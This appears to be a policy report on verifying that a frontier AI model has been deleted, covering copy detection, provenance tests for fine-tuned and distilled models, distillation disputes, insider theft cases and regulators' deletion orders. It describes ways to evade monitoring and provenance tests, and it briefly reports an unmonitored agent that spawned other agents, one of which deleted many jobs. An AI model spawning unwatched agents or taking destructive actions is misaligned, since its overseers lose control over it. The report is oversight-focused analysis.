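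The verifier would also have to finish its checks before the deletion, because checking the records of what the model said requires rerunning its answers with the exact weights. The developer's archive contains everything that went out over the wires, including a copy of the weights for every delivery, and the developer would have to delete those copies as well.

Taps on cables do not detect a drive that someone carries out of the data centre. The design by Cankaya and colleagues therefore relies on guards and sensors, with continuous monitoring of who enters and which devices they touch. Their paper does not cover this physical security, although its results depend on it.

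The taps also can't reveal a copy made before they were installed or at a site the verifier doesn't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task that would rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. The paper is concerned with sites that run thousands of chips for months and therefore need a lot of power and many workers, neither of which is needed to keep a copy on a drive in a safe.

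Most of the parts for such a system exist, but nobody has put them together. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, has used 60 tapping devices to record its trading traffic, and researchers at Rice University have reprogrammed a network switch into a gateway that removes hidden messages at high speed. Cankaya and colleagues have so far run only a slow software simulation of their own gateway. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The hard drives to store a year of traffic from 100,000 chips would cost about €22.5 million, less than one percent of the cost of the data centre.

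Baker and colleagues warn that it will probably be possible to evade such monitoring devices until much more research and testing is done. Even a perfect device would come too late for today's frontier models, because their developers trained and copied them without one.

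## Does a model derived from the deleted one count, and can it be traced?

A verifier searching for hidden copies may instead find a model derived from the original. The imaginary government customer, for example, might have trained its copies further on its own documents. The developer might also sell a smaller model trained on the large one's answers. Whoever writes the deletion order has to decide whether these count as "the model", and the verifier needs a way to recognise them.

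### From exact copies to students

Some derived models, including the compressed copies described earlier, inherit the original's weights. Fine-tuning starts from the original's weights and adjusts them with further training. Merging combines several models, most simply by averaging their corresponding weights. Pruning removes parts of a model, such as whole layers, and usually involves some retraining to recover lost performance.

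Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns to give similar answers without receiving the teacher's weights. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. These companies can use internal outputs, such as the teacher's full written reasoning and the probability it gave each possible next token. Outsiders usually see only the final answers, perhaps with a summary of the reasoning.

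The table lists derived models roughly by how close they are to the original. The last column is a guess at how a court would read an order that says only "the model".

| Derived model | What survives of the original's abilities | Would the order reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Everything | Yes |
| Compressed copy | Nearly everything, unless the compression is extreme | Almost certainly |
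| Fine-tuned model | Most abilities, though the new training may remove safeguards | Probably |
| Merged model | Depends on the original's share of the mix | Unclear |
| Pruned model | Most abilities after light pruning, fewer after heavy pruning | Probably |
| Student trained on internal outputs | Many of the abilities that the training text covered, often at a lower level | Probably not, unless the order mentions students |
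| Student trained on public answers | Some abilities, mainly those the questions targeted | Very unlikely |

An order that exempted fine-tuned models would be easy to evade, because the developer could fine-tune a copy for an hour and keep it. Orders can explicitly include derived models, as US regulators have done when a company built models from data it should not have had.

The difference between the last two rows is probably large. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a relevant experiment. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI trained two groups of initially identical student models, one on a stronger model's exact reasoning and the other on the summaries and final answers that users see. The first group generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result because it supports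 the company's decision to hide the reasoning from customers.

### Tracing with the weights in hand

A file's digital fingerprint identifies only exact copies. To recognise a fine-tuned or pruned model, the verifier has to compare the weights themselves.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of computing units, each with its own weights. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with their units in unrelated orders, even if they learned from the same text. Fine-tuning changes the weights but leaves the units in the same order. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to test whether two models have a common origin.

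Their test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, the first unit in a layer mostly pairs with the first, the second with the second, and so on. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is a random shuffle. Even with only ten units, a shuffle would put them all in the right order just once in

10! = 3,628,800

attempts. The real test doesn't require a perfect order. It measures how close the pairing comes to one and calculates how often unrelated models would do as well by chance.

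Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models that share the design of Meta's Llama-7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test found all 69. One of the models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in Llama 2's original training. A developer would therefore have to do a great deal of further training to disguise a copy, and even that might not work.

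The verifier can also choose the test's false-alarm rate. At a threshold of one in a billion, the test will wrongly link about one unrelated pair in a billion, provided the developer trained the original model in the usual way. As a harder check, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four stages with four versions of the test. The lowest of the 16 probabilities was 0.027, which is not unusual among 16 results.

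Someone can defeat the basic test by shuffling a model's units after fine-tuning, which doesn't change any of the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to handle this. It relies on each unit in these layers having two sets of incoming weights, which a shuffle must move together or the model stops working properly. The test matches units between two models using each set separately, then checks whether the two matchings agree. Every related pair among the 21 models had a p-value below about 10^-307, while the p-values for 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected by chance.

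The second test also works on models of different designs. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning the larger Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's layers Meta had used. The test also still recognised a fine-tuned model after Zhu and colleagues retrained any one of its 32 layers from scratch. They retrained only one layer at a time, so a developer that rebuilt every layer might escape detection.

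These tests need the original model's weights, which the deletion order is supposed to destroy, so the verifier would have to keep something to compare suspected derivatives with. Because the tests compare models layer by layer, a single layer kept in a sealed facility might be enough, and nobody could run the model from one layer. The verifier would have to take the layer before the deletion and confirm that it came from the right model.

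### Tracing from answers alone

A company that offers a suspect model as an online service may refuse to hand over its weights. The verifier can then only ask the model questions and compare its answers with the original's.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that checks whether two models' answers agree more than chance would explain. More than 90 percent of the pairs it flagged were related, and it found more than 80 percent of the related pairs, including some in which one model had been substantially fine-tuned. These rates are high enough to help decide whom to investigate, but too low to settle an accusation between rival states. The share of wrong accusations would also rise if related models were rarer than in the test sample.

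*Stemma* (2026) describes a test in which the verifier uses the original model's token probabilities to build revealing questions, then asks the suspect model those questions. The method assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to recognise the questions or alter its replies. That is reasonable for a company that has carelessly broken a licence, but a developer hiding a banned model would have a strong reason to filter the questions. The verifier should therefore keep them secret and ask them through ordinary accounts.

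A watermark could make tracing easier. The developer slightly biases its model's choice of words according to a secret pattern, which anyone who knows the secret can detect in a long enough text. A student trained on such text may pick up the pattern too. But the developer has to watermark the answers before releasing them, and Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* that later training can often weaken or remove the watermark. If the developer is the suspect, the verifier would also need its own copy of the secret.

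Without a watermark, the verifier can look for similarities in style. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student model's teacher from the student's summaries and answers. Shared word sequences were an unreliable guide, but students tended to copy their teachers' grammatical patterns, such as the order of nouns, verbs and adjectives.

### Why students are the hardest to trace

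Zhu and colleagues explicitly count a student model as independent of its teacher because the two started from different random weights. Their tests would therefore classify a student as independent even if it had learned everything from the deleted model. The verifier has to look instead for the teacher's influence on how the student uses language, which may be mixed with the influence of text from people and other models.

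Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, found that this is much easier with an earlier version of the suspect for comparison. They measure how badly each version predicts a possible teacher's answers, on average per token. If ℓ_R is the earlier version's error and ℓ_S is the suspect's, the teacher's score is

f = ℓ_R − ℓ_S

A high score means the suspect became better at predicting that teacher's answers between the two versions. The verifier scores every candidate teacher and picks the one with the highest score.

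To test the method, Rawat and colleagues trained 24 small student models on the answers of three teacher models and kept the 19 students that had improved. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. It also picked the right teacher from ten candidates for seven public models known to have learned from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

Those results apply when the true teacher is among the candidates. A verifier usually has to determine whether the suspect model learned from any of them, which requires a threshold. Rawat and colleagues checked for false alarms by removing the true teacher from the list and seeing whether the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher.

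| True teacher | Students detected | False alarms when the threshold was set using the same teacher's other students | False alarms when the threshold was set using other teachers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| **Total** | **13 of 19** | **0 of 19** | **5 of 19** |

A verifier could avoid most of the false alarms by training a few students on the original's answers before the deletion and using them to set the threshold. The missed students are a bigger problem. Llama 3.3 doesn't write out its reasoning, so its students may be the best guide to what happens when someone distills a model from public answers alone.

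The test also depends on the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers for the comparison, the method failed to identify the teacher of any of the seven public models. For many leading models, an outside auditor can see only summaries of the reasoning, so they couldn't run the full test. A verifier with a deletion order could demand a few hundred complete answers, including the reasoning, before the developer destroys the model.

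The method also needs the suspect's token probabilities and a suitable earlier version, which are easy to get for open models but not for secret ones. Other researchers have tried to work with less information. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) presents a method that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) covers models made up of many specialised parts and compares which parts handle which tasks. If only the models' answers are available, it trains stand-ins for both models and compares those.

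Rawat and colleagues tested student models that learned from a single teacher in the last stage of training. Companies may use several teachers at several stages, and those teachers may have learned from one another. When Rawat and colleagues applied the method to models of uncertain origin, Alibaba's QwQ-32B looked most like a student of DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's o1 ranked near the top as a possible teacher of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers call these results preliminary.

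### The dispute over Chinese distillation

In 2026 American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. In February Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had collected over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic later accused operators linked to Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.

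In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much higher figures. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot from May through July, and more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader claim that month in a joint advisory, which names six companies and describes distillation as the "critical core" of their AI development. Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025.

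China rejected the accusations. A commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The foreign ministry urged Washington to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

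In February, Anthropic used its own records as evidence, matching internet addresses and other account data to the companies and in some cases to particular employees. OpenAI described a similar campaign in September and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Even good account records show only that someone collected a model's answers, not which models learned from them or how much those models gained.

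They also miss answers that reached a developer indirectly. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) says some of the text came from resellers who sold transcripts of users' conversations. Those users would look like ordinary customers in Anthropic's logs.

For a deletion order, the text collected from the teacher model may matter more than the student models that already exist. Deleting the teacher would leave that text untouched, and whoever had it could train a new student years later. If each of the 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token, the text would take up roughly 600 gigabytes, less than the imaginary model.

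Both American companies have since made their models' reasoning harder to extract. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attacks aimed at reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. That should limit future student models, but it doesn't remove text that people have already saved.

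### Where to draw the line

The narrowest workable rule would cover every model that inherits weights from the original. A verifier with access to a suspect model's weights could enforce this rule fairly well using tests like those of Zhu and colleagues. But the rule would let the developer train a student model on the original's full internal reasoning, delete the original in front of witnesses, and keep most of the abilities that had worried the government.

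A rule covering every model trained on the original's outputs would close this loophole, but it would reach much too far. People post chatbot answers all over the web, so almost any new model trained on web text will have been trained on some of them. The developer's next model has probably been trained on its predecessor's outputs too. If the rule extended to models trained on the outputs of covered models, deleting one American model could mean deleting Chinese models whose developers had never used it.

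Better detection wouldn't solve this. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, the test could identify a student model's teacher after the student had trained on 32 examples, far too few to pass on much ability. The test can therefore show that a model learned from the original's answers without showing that it learned anything dangerous.

A rule could instead cover developers who deliberately trained a student model on a large number of the original's outputs. The verifier could search an inspected company's training data for those outputs, especially if the company had committed to the data in advance, as in Cankaya's example of a treaty rule. A foreign developer that bought transcripts from a reseller would be much harder to catch.

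The Sanders and Casar bill largely avoids the question of whether one model was derived from another, because it defines banned systems by what they can do. A student model with the banned abilities would be illegal whether or not anyone could identify its teacher. But a government using this approach would have to find and test every sufficiently capable model, including those not derived from the one it had ordered destroyed.

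The most practical rule for a single deletion order would probably cover all models that inherited weights from the deleted one, plus any student model that the developer or its partners trained on internal outputs. The order should also require the developer and its partners to destroy their stored collections of those outputs. Students that outsiders trained on public answers would need a separate law based on abilities, because the developer doesn't control them and may not know they exist.

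## Can copies taken by insiders or thieves be found?

A deletion order can cover every derived model and still miss a copy that an employee took home or a hacker stole. Wiping tests and weight comparisons work only on a machine or file that the verifier already has. To find a stolen copy, the verifier usually needs a person who knows about it or a trace that the person left.

### Who can reach the weights

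*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by RAND, an American research institute, examines how attackers might steal a frontier model. It sets out five levels of security, the lowest of which should stop amateurs and the highest of which might stop the most capable states. It also urges developers to give fewer people access to the weights, run programmes to detect insider threats and hire outsiders to test their defences.

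Developers have followed this advice only in part. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (attacksurfaceai) places frontier companies now at roughly RAND's third level, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not states. Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* suggests that insider-threat programmes have not grown at every developer.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists ten controls meant to protect its model weights. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights, and only company-managed devices can log in to the systems that hold them. Cloud storage rules block anyone from writing the weights to an outside location. Limits on outgoing data make the theft of a multi-terabyte file slow enough to notice, though a compressed copy would take less time. The approvals and logins leave records that would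 give a verifier a list of people to start with.

The same report excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats these controls are meant to stop. Anthropic defines them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so the excluded insiders are the employees best placed to take a copy. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the exclusion still applied in August, and that Anthropic believes no frontier developer can yet protect against such insiders or against states with novel attacks.

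Insiders now include AI agents. ai.rud.is describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company noticed because the jobs disappeared. It believes the agent made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

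Anthropic wants to close such gaps by January 1, 2027. Its safety roadmap calls the goal "eyes on everything" and describes central records of all critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems.

### How the known leaks came to light

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a public download link for the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies or download tools, but people were sharing the files directly between their own computers, so there was no central server to remove them from. Within weeks, programmers were running the smallest version on laptops.

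The second well-known leak came through a customer. In late January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer. A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model. He didn't demand its removal and only suggested on the model's page that the user credit Mistral. Removing the page would have achieved little because other people had already downloaded the files.

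Both leaks were easy to discover because the person responsible wanted others to have the model. Someone who takes a copy for a rival company or a government has no reason to publish it, so we can infer little from these cases about how many secret thefts there have been.

The theft of other AI secrets better shows how long a theft can go unnoticed. According to a US indictment, Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, uploaded more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022. Google noticed a later upload in December 2023 and questioned him. He signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier files. Mugglehead's *Engineer charged with stealing Google's AI secrets for China, arrested in California* reports that Google then learned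 he had appeared at a Beijing conference as the chief executive of a company called Zhisuan. Google found the 500 files only after learning this. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

Luck also played a part in two cases from 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip alerted Anthropic to contractors who were using its models without permission, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The contractors could use the models for several weeks but didn't obtain any weights. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out. In a lawsuit that July, Apple said that a software bug had let a former employee, by then at OpenAI, reach confidential files for weeks after leaving. According to Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026),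 Apple found the bug while investigating internal messages.

### What a court can do: the xAI case

Courts have long experience with employees who copy secret files before changing jobs. The company usually asks for a forensic examiner, who makes an exact copy, called an image, of everything on each device, including the remains of deleted files. The examiner searches the image for the stolen files and for signs that someone moved them elsewhere, then deletes the files from the device. If the stolen files were a model's weights, the image would contain them too, so the verifier would have to add the images to its list of copies.

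Searches can also turn up copies that a device's owner never meant to make. In a 2025 US District Court case, a defendant said that his iPhone had created temporary files while he was printing screenshots to use as evidence. Covetrus, the company suing him, asked the court to have an examiner image the phone and purge the company's documents from it.

Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* describes a lawsuit in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accuses former engineer Xuechen Li of stealing trade secrets. Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped train its chatbot, Grok. He allegedly copied the secrets onto his own devices on July 25, 2025, the day he sold a second batch of company shares. xAI's security monitoring detected the copying on August 11, according to The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order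 to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI*. Li had already accepted a job at OpenAI. At a meeting with lawyers present, he allegedly admitted in writing that he had taken files and tried to hide it.

xAI sued, and on September 2 Judge Rita Lin granted most of what it wanted. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to hand over his personal devices, online accounts and passwords, so that an examiner could find and delete xAI's files. He also had to list every place where he had ever kept or opened them, answer written questions under oath within seven days and testify in person within ten. Until xAI confirmed that the files were gone, he could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor.

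The order also barred Li from deleting anything himself. Someone who wipes a laptop also destroys the evidence of where its files went. A government that orders a model destroyed should probably follow the same sequence, by having staff hand over their devices unaltered and allowing the copies to be deleted only after an examiner has searched the devices.

Even a flawless examination under this order could not have shown that no other copy existed. It took place at least 39 days after the alleged copying, and Li could have given the files to someone else in that time. The order banned anyone working with him from keeping the files, but it gave the examiner access only to Li's own devices and accounts. If Li had left a drive off his list, the examiner might or might not have found a record of it on his laptop. The exclusion of devices and accounts that Li had not used since joining xAI mattered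 less, because he could hardly have copied the files to them without using them.

The sworn answers could have filled some of these gaps, but Li could refuse to give them. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that he also faced a criminal investigation, and his lawyer argued that parts of the order could force him to incriminate himself. Judge Lin let him object to the parts most likely to reveal an unknown copy, which required him to hand over devices, list storage places and answer questions. The judge postponed deciding whether he would have to comply anyway. The bans on using and deleting the files still applied.

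xAI had even less success in finding out whether anything had reached OpenAI. Judge Lin dismissed its separate suit against OpenAI in February 2026 and again in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she ruled that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Beck Reed Riden, a law firm, points out in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that tracing stolen code inside a rival's model requires a kind of forensic access that isn't available before discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side has to hand over evidence. A company whose suit fails earlier never gets that access. Stolen weights would be easier to recognise than stolen code, thanks to the tests for derived models, but the verifier would still need a legal right to look.

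### Interviews, rewards and amnesties

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much a verifier could learn from the people involved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) ranks whistleblower programmes and interviews among the methods "likely to be effective", with strong precedent. Baker and colleagues agree that these methods are simple and could start soon, but rate their effectiveness as unclear. The success of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain, and the success of interviews depends on how well those accomplices lie.

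The number of accomplices makes a large difference. If each person who knows a secret has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of *k* people does so is

1 − 0.95^k

That probability is more than 99 percent for a secret training project with 100 staff, but only 14 percent for a drive that three people know about. A thief working alone has no accomplice who could report them. Scher and Thiergart's optimism is therefore less justified for a single stored copy.

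Rewards could raise the 5 percent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, an investment bank, shared $83 million from a $415 million settlement. At the same rates, a fine of $20 million a day, the maximum in the AI Kill Switch Act, would produce a reward of $2 million to $6 million for each day. A treaty between states might produce no fines to share, in which case its members would have to fund the rewards.

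Financial rewards won't help if employees can't contact the verifier. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined government or company might prevent such contact, and suggest regular in-person interviews. Since everyone would be interviewed, it would also be harder to tell who had talked. The verifier would still have to check each report against physical evidence, because large rewards attract false claims and defectors have misled governments, notably about Iraq.

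An amnesty might work better for people who hold copies themselves. Wasil and colleagues propose five incentives, including rewards, anonymous reporting and job protection, but not amnesty. The xAI case suggests a reason to add it. Once US prosecutors promise not to use a person's answers, or anything they learn from those answers, against that person, a court can compel the person to answer. Immunity would therefore have removed the main legal obstacle to questioning Li, though granting it might have weakened the prosecutors' case.

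For the imaginary developer, an amnesty would probably recover most of the ten test copies in researchers' personal folders. Those researchers never meant to steal anything, and the threat of prison might otherwise lead them to keep quiet or secretly delete the files. The amnesty should cover only copies made before its announcement, so that it doesn't protect anyone who makes a new one. Someone who wants to keep the model could still hand in one copy and keep another.

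### How much a failed search should reassure

Suppose 200 people have had access to the imaginary model's weights, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of holding a copy. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one person has a copy is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18

The verifier then interviews everyone and examines their devices. If a copy exists, this search has a 60 percent chance of finding it, but the verifier finds nothing. The chance that a copy exists falls to

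(0.18 × 0.4) / (0.18 × 0.4 + 0.82) ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percent. Another search that was equally good and truly independent would lower it to about 3 percent. Repeating the same interviews would do much less, because a person who lied successfully once can probably do it again.

The 0.1 percent is invented, and no one can reliably measure it, because the known cases include only people who got caught. The result depends heavily on it. At 0.01 percent per person, the chance before any search would be 2 percent, and at 1 percent per person it would be 87 percent.

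A developer can control how many people have access. If only ten people had ever had access, the chance that a copy exists would be about 1 percent before any search. With 200 people, a search would need to find copies about 95 percent of the time to bring the chance that low. This supports RAND's advice to restrict access, but the developer has to follow it from the start of training. Removing 190 people from the access list later doesn't remove any copies they have already made, and people who have left the company still count toward the total.

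The calculation also assumes independence, meaning that one person having a copy doesn't change the chance that anyone else has one. Ordinary office habits break this assumption. If one team routinely saves checkpoints to personal folders, several of its members will probably have copies. For a given average risk per person, such clustering makes it less likely that any copy exists, but there will be more copies if one does.

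A state-backed effort breaks the assumption more seriously. A government that wants to keep a copy can order someone to take it, rather than wait for one of 200 employees to do so, and can then protect that person and tell the others what to say. The 0.1 percent figure then no longer applies, and the interviews and device searches are all likely to fail together.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of such an effort and the same search would have only a 10 percent chance of exposing it. The table compares this with the two earlier cases.

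| Who might hold a copy | Chance of a copy before the search | Chance after the search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people acting independently | 1% | 0.4% |
| 200 people acting independently | 18% | 8% |
| The same 200 people, plus a possible state-backed effort | 22% | 13% |

In the last row, the search rules out many ordinary thefts, but the chance of a state-backed copy stays at about 5 percent. To lower that figure, the verifier would need evidence that the state doesn't control, such as intercepted messages or a witness who has left the country.

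## How do regulators check that a company has deleted data and models?

Regulators usually order a company to delete data or models, then accept its written statement, often under oath, that it has done so. They rarely search for hidden copies. A company that lies takes a legal risk, but its statement does not show what is still on its servers or drives. A regulator later searched Cambridge Analytica's machines, which makes it possible to compare that company's statements with what had happened.

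### Cambridge Analytica's assurances

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, ran a personality quiz on Facebook that collected data about the people who took it and their friends. About 320,000 people took the quiz, and Facebook estimated that it exposed the data of up to 87 million people. Kogan's company supplied data on roughly 30 million American voters to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, which used the data to build models for targeting voters.

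Facebook learned of this from the press in December 2015 and asked Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and everything derived from it. In January 2016 the company confirmed by email that it had deleted the raw data. Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica ‘Retained Facebook Data Derivatives’* points out that the email mentioned only "the data we received from Dr Kogan", so it did not cover the models. According to Engadget's *Cambridge Analytica Facebook data models survived until 2017* (2018), the company said its lawyers had confirmed in September 2016 that the derived data had also been deleted. In April 2017 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, signed a certificate describing the data as "accounted for and permanently deleted and destroyed from both active and redundant storage", but Facebook did not check whether this was true.

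In March 2018 newspapers reported that the data had survived, relying largely on Christopher Wylie, a former employee. Facebook then announced that it was sending in auditors (Fortune, 2018), but they withdrew at the request of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, which had begun its own investigation. On March 19 the Information Commissioner said publicly that her office would seek a warrant. The search didn't begin until the evening of March 23, so people at the company had four days in which they could have removed material.

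### What the investigators found

The ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) reports that investigators found disconnected and physically damaged servers at one site, and that specialists examined them component by component. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) lists 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents among the material it reviewed. Some of the devices were encrypted.

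Most of what is known about the deletions comes from internal emails and interviews with former employees. In early 2016 employees searched the servers by keyword for Kogan's data and deleted what they found. In April 2017, around the time Nix signed the certificate, they ran scripts to delete more of it from linked databases and backup files, including a database called "kogan_import" and files in Amazon's cloud. The first assurance was therefore false, and the company still had some of the data more than a year later, after the 2016 US election. Employees also told the ICO that some models derived from the data might never have been deleted.

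The first assurance may still have been honest. Cambridge Analytica kept poor records, and its staff used several email accounts interchangeably. A keyword search finds only files named or labelled in the expected way. As scrutiny grew, the staff were unsure how well the deletion had worked.

There were also copies outside the company. Investigators found data in personal Gmail accounts and evidence that Kogan's company had shared some with two universities and another firm. They could not always tell whether a file came from Kogan's quiz. The ICO required the people and organisations it had contacted to certify that they had deleted their copies. Certificates of this kind had misled Facebook, although these holders knew that the regulator was willing to search. The ICO also had to ensure that any data and models in the seized material were destroyed before returning it.

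The investigation lasted until October 2020, and none of the resulting penalties was for a false assurance of deletion. Facebook paid £500,000 for its own failures. Cambridge Analytica's parent company paid £18,000 for ignoring an order about a professor's request to see his data, and Nix was banned from serving as a company director for seven years. The ICO would have fined Cambridge Analytica heavily for misusing the data, but the company had gone into administration in May 2018, and the ICO decided that a fine would only take money from its creditors.

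### The FTC's model deletion orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Cambridge Analytica in 2019 to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. By then the company was bankrupt. Since 2021 the FTC has issued similar orders to businesses that were still operating.

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, had used customers' photos to develop face recognition and had kept photos from deactivated accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and videos from deactivated accounts. Everalbum had 90 days to delete face embeddings (sets of numbers that describe a face) made without a user's consent, as well as "Affected Work Product", a term that covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's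 users.

Because the order covers models developed even "in part" with photos from Ever, it would apply to a model trained on a million photos if only one came from the app. It would probably also apply to a fine-tuned version of that model, because Everalbum would have developed it partly with the same photos. The FTC would not have to compare the two models' weights, but it would need reliable records of how the company had trained them.

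Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. If another law required it to keep something, it had to describe what it was keeping and why, then swear to the deletion within 30 days of that requirement ending. This is a practical way to handle conflicts between an order to destroy a model and an order to preserve evidence. A year later, the company had to send the FTC a sworn compliance report. The FTC could also demand records and further sworn reports with ten days' notice, and interview anyone at the company who agreed.

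The FTC's order against Everalbum lasts 20 years. It imposed no fine, but violating a final FTC order can cost about $53,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate one. Keeping one forbidden model for a year could cost about $19 million. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, had little reason to take that risk. It said that before the settlement it had already released a new model trained without Ever users' data.

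The second order concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children owned by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. The US Department of Justice's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc. Agree* quotes the FTC's chair as saying that the companies had illegally collected health information from children as young as eight. The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million. According to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, they had 90 days to destroy any model or algorithm developed even partly with the children's information, and to swear that they had done so. A federal court approved the order on March 3, 2022, so a breach could also be contempt of court. The order also required the companies to report on their compliance, as FTC orders usually do.

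Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, announced in December 2023, banned Rite Aid from using the technology in its stores for five years. The company had 45 days to destroy the photos and videos involved, along with "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom".

Rite Aid also had 60 days to identify every third party, except government bodies, that had received the material, tell each one to delete it, demand written confirmation and forward the replies to the FTC. Under the same rule, the imaginary developer would have to contact its cloud partners but not the government customer that made four copies of its own.

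| | Everalbum (2021) | WW and Kurbo (2022) | Rite Aid (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the forbidden models | Biometric data from Ever users | Children's data from Kurbo | Photos and videos used for facial recognition |
| Deadline for destroying models | 90 days | 90 days | 45 days |
| Required evidence | Sworn statement | Sworn statement | Sworn statement, plus any replies from third parties |
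| Fine | None | $1.5 million | None |
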